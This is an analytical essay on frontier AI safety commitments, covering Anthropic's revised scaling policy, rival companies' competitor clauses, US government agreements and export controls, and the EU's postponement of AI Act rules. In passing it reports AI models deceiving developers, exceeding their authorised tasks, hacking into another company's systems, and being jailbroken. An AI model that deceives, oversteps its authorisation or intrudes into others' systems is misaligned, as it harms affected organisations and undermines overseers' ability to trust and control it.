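The remaining premise is that strict thresholds give a company an incentive not to declare them crossed, since doing so triggers expensive safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists this among Anthropic's justifications. One episode shows how this pressure could arise. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later.

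The episode does not show that Anthropic acted on the incentive. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, and in May 2025 it had applied stronger safeguards to a model while still unsure whether they were necessary. Those safeguards were within Anthropic's means, however, and the incentive would be strongest when a company lacks the means to apply the safeguards. A company could also remove the incentive by keeping the consequences of crossing a threshold but letting outsiders decide when a model has crossed it.

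Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new version. It had expected the thresholds to create agreement about risk, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Larger laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Politicians had also shifted their attention towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged the highest of RAND's security levels "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

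Anthropic had designed the pause for cases where it could build a model but not protect it. The impossibility of a safeguard is therefore a much weaker reason to drop the pause, though it is a good reason not to promise the safeguard by a certain date.

### GovAI's criticisms and the question of trust

The revision first alarmed Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, but they came to cautiously favour it. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They think doing so under the old policy would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and that there will be less reaction if Anthropic acknowledges the unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and justifies deploying anyway. They also fear that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own promises without adopting Risk Reports.

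Some of their criticisms concern steps Anthropic could have taken alone without giving up much, such as promising minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Instead, it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to redact. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had until then.

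In Anthropic's defence, they say it had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could admit in advance that it would probably not pause, which they think was the best option. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

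The charge that outsiders had relied on the promise is harder to answer. Many readers took the pause to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them, although the competitor clause had been in a footnote since 2024. Many companies had modelled their own frameworks on Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had drawn on these frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes what it gave up as "implied unilateral commitments". The word "implied" comes from the 2023 policy, but it understates the commitment, because Anthropic also wrote outright in that document that it committed to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped its containment measures. As late as May 2025 it still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so readers who missed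 the footnote had good reason to believe the promise.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

Like Anthropic, other companies made their safeguards depend on their rivals. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Its rewritten framework of April 2025 added a clause on rivals that release dangerous systems without comparable protection. Google DeepMind had added a shorter and looser clause to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has a similar effect because its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a model that offers attackers only what they could get elsewhere does not cross those thresholds.

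| Framework | When the term applies | What the company may do | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one rival is careless | Proceed without the safeguards it recommends for the industry | It must explain itself in a Risk Report, with approval from its board and trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
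| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own | The clause sets none |
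| Meta, February 2025 | Attackers could get the same help elsewhere | Treat the model as below the threshold | The company makes the comparison itself |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these as written. It requires the company to stay more protective than its worst rival and to make a public announcement, which gives critics something to contest. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the requirement with only slightly better ones.

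### Whether the revisions fit the Seoul pledge

Anthropic published its changes and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires, but the revision itself is harder to reconcile with the pledge. Clause IV, the promise not to develop or deploy a model above the company's thresholds, makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can describe the absolute level of risk as high in a Risk Report and still go ahead if it explains why the benefits justify doing so. If "high" means above the level that Anthropic considers intolerable, clause IV rules this out.

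Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds. Much as Meta does, it might define intolerable risk as the risk its own model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. This would comply with the pledge's wording, but the limit would rise each time any developer, including one that never signed, released a dangerous model.

The competitor clauses are therefore best seen as unilateral revisions that prepare for a breach. A company would break its Seoul promise only if it relied on such a clause to build or release a model it could not otherwise justify. Outsiders might not find out, although OpenAI has promised to announce such a decision and Anthropic might disclose one in a Risk Report.

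### A disputed release and a cancelled one

A company can also keep its framework unchanged and dispute what it requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the framework requires at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group also alleged that OpenAI had breached California's SB 53, Fortune reported that month.

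OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both strong hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

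OpenAI itself published both the model's rating and its reading of the rule, so the dispute is over what the rule's wording meant. OpenAI may be right about what it had intended, but a company that finds its own rule ambiguous can amend the text before a launch. OpenAI instead interpreted the rule in its own favour when it released the model, which had the same effect as an amendment without changing the text. Unlike the Seoul pledge, SB 53 lets California's attorney general take the matter to court.

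Seven months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it did so because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in September that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

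This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release while its competitors continue, even though Anthropic's argument suggests that doing so is a major sacrifice. It is weaker evidence that written promises work. Jain referred to the company's standards, which may not be the thresholds in its published framework. The company may also have had a commercial reason to withhold the model, since one that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. It also gave up little if a replacement was ready within about two months.

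### Amodei's proposal for mandatory pacing

Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had begun to ask for the regulation that Williams and Freund thought the company should pursue. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he argued that the whole industry should slow down. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law for all frontier developers.

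Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises its five parts:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of an employee.
- A waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days, would apply before a powerful new model could help to develop its successors.
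- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further.

The last of these resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every frontier developer in the United States. Amodei argues that legislation is needed because one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, as reported in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic's chief proposes limits on model training"). Anthropic's own revision is an example of a company backing out in this way. Amodei made the argument while welcoming a White House pact that AI companies had signed in September.

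Amodei also announced steps that no rule required. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. And it planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Anthropic therefore slowed down nine months after it gave up the duty to do so, but it chose the length of the delay and could end it at any time. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

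The plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the established companies they are supposed to restrain. He had said the same of Anthropic's earlier proposals. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account, quotes Sacks's warning in August that models would queue for government tests as drivers queue for licences, and that China would win as a result. The delay he describes is a real drawback, and it would hurt small developers most if the law covered them. But Amodei's proposal is for frontier companies, and it would slow all of them, including Anthropic.

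In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had also objected to the September essay. He agreed that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He also noted that the man calling for a slower race was in the lead. The November plan meets part of his objection by giving the government power to block models.

Others think it does too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the proposals on risk reports and testing but doubts that they would constrain companies much. The major labs already test their models before release, and he expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy a reporting rule without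 taking it seriously. He points out that Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Even the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted, have not received the full access the companies promised, because the companies still want to protect their intellectual property.

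## US agreements with AI companies in 2023 and 2026

The United States has no federal law on how companies test and release frontier models, which is why Amodei is asking for one. Two administrations have instead made agreements with the companies. In the first, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit.

### What sixteen companies promised in 2023

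The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented their promises as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

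The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Congress has still not passed a law to replace them.

The White House changed which models the commitments covered between the first and second groups of signatories. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that never overtook its rivals would have had to do very little. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

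### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, a company earned a point if it showed that it limited access to its model weights to staff who needed it. The researchers accepted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

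The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangerous abilities and other flaws | 35% |
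| Information sharing | Exchange information on risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders | 17% or 23% |
| Reports by outsiders | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Watermarking | Help people to recognise audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
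| Research on social risks | Work on problems such as bias, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Public benefit | Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education | 35% |

The study by Wang and colleagues is inconsistent on weight security. Its abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. Palantir is one of the eleven, but a table in the results gives it full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Weight security has the lowest average with either figure.

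A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well, not disclose how, and score zero. Companies had a legitimate reason to withhold details of their defences, since these could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk. Some zeros may also reflect a poor fit between the commitment and the company, since the same text went to companies that mostly do not develop their own models.

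The scores can also overstate companies' compliance. Eight of the sixteen companies did not make audio or image models and received the watermarking points automatically, although the other eight averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies already had a commercial reason to do. The study therefore cannot show how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

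The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the September group. The two extra months explain little of this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. The type of company does seem to have mattered more than when it signed. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%, below the September group's average.

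An earlier article in MIT Technology Review, based on answers from six of the first seven signatories, reached broadly similar conclusions. It found more evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than of information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role and require regular public reports, perhaps starting six months after companies sign.

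### Testing agreements with the government

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for testing. The institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

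On 5 May 2026, CAISI extended the arrangement to three more developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate their models before and after public release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that safeguards might hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

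According to the same announcement, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson described both partnerships as ongoing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

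NIST explained why the terms had changed but did not list the changes. The companies may now have to hand over more or less than before, or CAISI may be testing for different things. The last is a reasonable guess, because NIST's announcement focuses on national security and competition with other countries. The parties agreed to the revisions, so neither side broke a promise to the other. But the 2024 agreements had also reassured outsiders, who can't tell whether the new versions are stronger or weaker.

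### The executive order of June 2026

CAISI's agreements covered five developers, each on its own terms. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order to create a common procedure for the most capable models. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he had abruptly withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing ceremony. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, the signed version differed mainly in shortening the government's review from 90 days to 30.

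The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the model went to those partners. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could arguably take part by giving the government a single day of access. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

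Section 3 of the order, which sets up this procedure, states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models, but it does not rule one out. Section 5 preserves federal agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public, were the company's most powerful models. Anthropic disabled access to both, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

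Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export requires a licence. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere, including in the United States. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, particularly a provision on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

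The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the letter was justified. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Amazon had warned the government about jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards, and that officials said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic called the flaws minor and common to other companies' models. The Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials created the worst kind of licensing system, one that applies after release and has no agreed threshold.

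The government relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases for these models, but did not elaborate. He also reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

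OpenAI received similar treatment without any public order. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable. It released the model publicly on 9 July.

### The framework that nobody published

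On 4 August, officials reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House had no plans to release the framework and would show the details only to potential participants. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. That month, the legal group Protect Democracy requested government records on the framework (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

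A fair argument for keeping the hacking tests secret is that developers could train their models to do badly on tests they had seen. This does not justify hiding the rest of the framework, such as how long reviews last, what happens if officials find a problem, and whether a company may release the model anyway. Outsiders need to see those terms to tell whether a company has kept the agreement or the government has exceeded it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* argues that any trigger, published or classified, should be only a first screen. Officials would also need tests for dangerous abilities, checks on models that developers alter after training, and the authority to update their criteria.

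One feature of the framework that did become public is its exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported. The framework therefore doesn't cover China's leading open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, and American developers that accept a delay have no assurance that these rivals will wait. A voluntary American procedure could hardly have bound Chinese companies even if it had included open models.

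### Whether these agreements are voluntary

All the US agreements are voluntary in the legal sense, meaning a company may refuse them without breaking the law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and that the government now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It adds that Congress never explicitly gave the president this authority.

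A second article in Just Security says that a mandatory review before release would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt without one. That protects companies against a formal licensing rule, but it may protect them less against a letter to a single company that cites an existing export law. Anthropic's models were restricted for only 18 days, and few lawsuits produce a final ruling that fast. A company in the middle of a launch also has strong reasons to settle instead of suing.

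Government pressure does not fully explain the companies' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, almost two years before the export controls, and companies benefit when evaluators find flaws that their own staff missed. The 12 June letter followed a complaint about jailbreaks, and Anthropic could not have been punished for refusing a framework that did not yet exist. But Anthropic made the commitment on future releases that Lutnick recorded on 26 June while the government was still keeping Fable 5 off the market, so that commitment is poor evidence of free consent. OpenAI's restricted launch came two weeks after the 12 June letter, when any developer could see the possible consequences of a dispute with the government.

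A threat like this gives companies a reason to keep their agreements only if breaking them makes punishment more likely. Suppose a ban would cost a company 30 units. If refusing to share a model raised the chance of a ban from 10% to 60%, refusal would cost 15 units on average, and the company would share unless sharing cost it more than that. If officials were just as likely to ban the models of companies that cooperated, refusal would cost nothing extra. Anthropic received the 12 June letter despite having a testing agreement with CAISI. A company could reasonably conclude that good relations with officials matter more than compliance with any particular term.

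The Brennan Center (2026) suggested within days that the letter might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The administration's next agreement with the companies was public and much milder, but it left the same power in place.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

After several AI leaders had called for a slowdown, Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September, where they signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Trump, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. All six companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023 and have their own frontier models, are not among the six.

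Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are operating as intended.
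- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The reference to hacking was a response to recent events. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models.

The promise of external auditors and board committees is an advance, because Stelling and colleagues found that the typical safety framework was furthest behind the best existing practice in governance. But none of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model, whereas the Seoul pledge does for risks above the company's thresholds. The auditor also checks only whether the controls operate as the company intended, so weak controls that work as designed could pass.

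The National Law Review notes that the text also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, or what the board committee must do with a serious finding. Each company may choose and pay its own auditor, and need not publish the reports. No agency supervises compliance, and companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments, whereas the EU can fine developers that break its rules. The signatories did write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

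### The deadlines set in December

The September text contained no dates. A White House task force on AI met the six signatories on 3 December to set some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the White House's statement. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter in October.

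By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls into practice. A longer quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes this announcement as "a roadmap and timeline", so the controls themselves may come later. The companies have committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the accord nonbinding.

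In early December 2026 all of these steps were pending, and no company had missed one. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check. The White House's quoted statement set no date for a first audit, so a company could meet every deadline with a signed contract, a plan, its own set of standards and one board meeting, without any outsider having examined a model.

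### Whether anyone could enforce the pact

Trump called the pact "morally binding", and the National Law Review concludes that a company faces no legal consequence for failing to comply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish companies that break their promises, because they made them publicly. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The FTC has long used that rule against firms that violated their own privacy policies, and it can do so even if the promise includes no penalty clause.

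The pact's wording partly supports this argument. According to the text, the four layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so a company could not easily claim that nobody outside the White House was supposed to rely on them. The December dates also help, because whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December is a question of fact. "Robust" internal controls are harder to judge, and a company with mediocre ones could defend the word for years. The promise that board committees "will aim" to meet is much weaker, since a company could miss the date and still say it had tried.

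But the FTC would have to choose to bring a case. The administration that would enforce the pact also negotiated it, and Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and opposes federal legislation. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump was asked about misuse of the models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would respond, but not the FTC. That omission proves little, because he was talking more about bad actors than broken promises. A company could also reduce its legal risk by announcing that it was leaving the pact, which would make it harder to argue that later customers had been misled. The FTC also could not accuse developers of breaking the pact if they had never signed it.

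FTC action is therefore possible on the few specific promises but unlikely to work on the rest. It would also have applied to the 2023 commitments, which were just as public but mostly vaguer. Cato worries instead that the government has too much discretion. The text does not specify whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether officials could respond to a bad one with export controls, which they used on Mythos and Fable. Officials have shown they can take a model off the market within a day, whether or not its developer has broken an agreement.

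Any FTC case would also need evidence. The companies agreed to announce their plans for internal controls by 31 December, but the quoted statement does not require them to name their auditors or publish the auditors' findings. Investigators could demand that information, but customers and competitors would have to rely on what each company chose to disclose, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the 2023 promises.

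## How EU states postponed parts of the AI Act

Unlike the American agreements, the EU's AI Act sets legal duties, dates and fines that apply in all 27 member states. But on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the Act's most demanding rules were due to apply, an amendment postponed those rules by 12 to 16 months. The EU made the change lawfully, but one of its stated reasons was that member states were late in meeting one of the Act's existing requirements.

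### High-risk systems and the original dates

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Act has stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It bans some systems outright, requires transparency about others, and places few requirements on those with minimal risk. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the category just below the banned ones, only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as training data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

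A stand-alone system counts as high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, which includes identifying people by their physical features, choosing between job applicants and assisting judges. AI in a product counts as high-risk if it has a safety role and EU safety law requires an outside body to check the product, as it does for many medical devices.

These rules depend on work the Act left to others. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and a company that follows them can presume that its system complies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes guidelines on what the rules mean. Each member state must name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale and can fine companies. Each state must also name a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that test certain systems before sale.

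The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain AI practices took effect on 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for states to name their supervisory authorities. Those authorities would have had a year to prepare before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products were due a year later.

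### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and guidance. Once the Commission decided that these were available, stand-alone systems would have six months to comply and AI in products would have a year, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) noted that the rules would start at most 16 months late even if the Commission never made that decision.

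The proposal then went to the Council, where national ministers sit, and to the European Parliament. In February 2026, 21 governments sent comments on one draft, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council settled its position on 13 March and the Parliament on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Parliament's committees had voted for fixed dates by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reported that they thought letting the Commission decide the start date would create unacceptable uncertainty.

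Negotiators hoped to finish in late April but could not agree on AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Matheson's *Provisional agreement reached on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) recounts that the original rules would apply if the amendment was not in force by 2 August, and that stakeholders were pressing for a final text before then. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, the first set of changes to the Act since its adoption, according to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

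The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The EU published the amendment on 24 July. By default, a new regulation takes effect 20 days after publication. That would have been 13 August, which was too late, so the legislators made this one take effect on the third day after publication, as a matter of urgency.

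The deal contained the fixed dates that Parliament wanted. For stand-alone systems, the new date is the latest that the Commission's scheme would have allowed, so legislators gave up any chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had found on 1 January 2027 that companies had what they needed, the rules would have applied from 1 July under its scheme, five months before the date now in law. But companies help to write the standards, and by writing them slowly they could have delayed the rules up to the scheme's 16-month limit.

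### What changed and what stayed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved four dates and added a ban, but did not change a deadline that most states had already missed.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
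| A national "sandbox", where companies can try out new AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Naming of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

For some systems, the postponement works as a lasting exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that if one unit is sold before that date, later copies of the same model are exempt too. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 may therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old dates, the tool would have had to comply from its launch. Public authorities' systems lose this exemption in August 2030. Other systems may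 lose it sooner because developers often redesign AI products, though the exemption gives them a reason to avoid significant changes.

Besides postponing deadlines, the amendment loosened some requirements. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. This weakened a duty already in force, although the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people.

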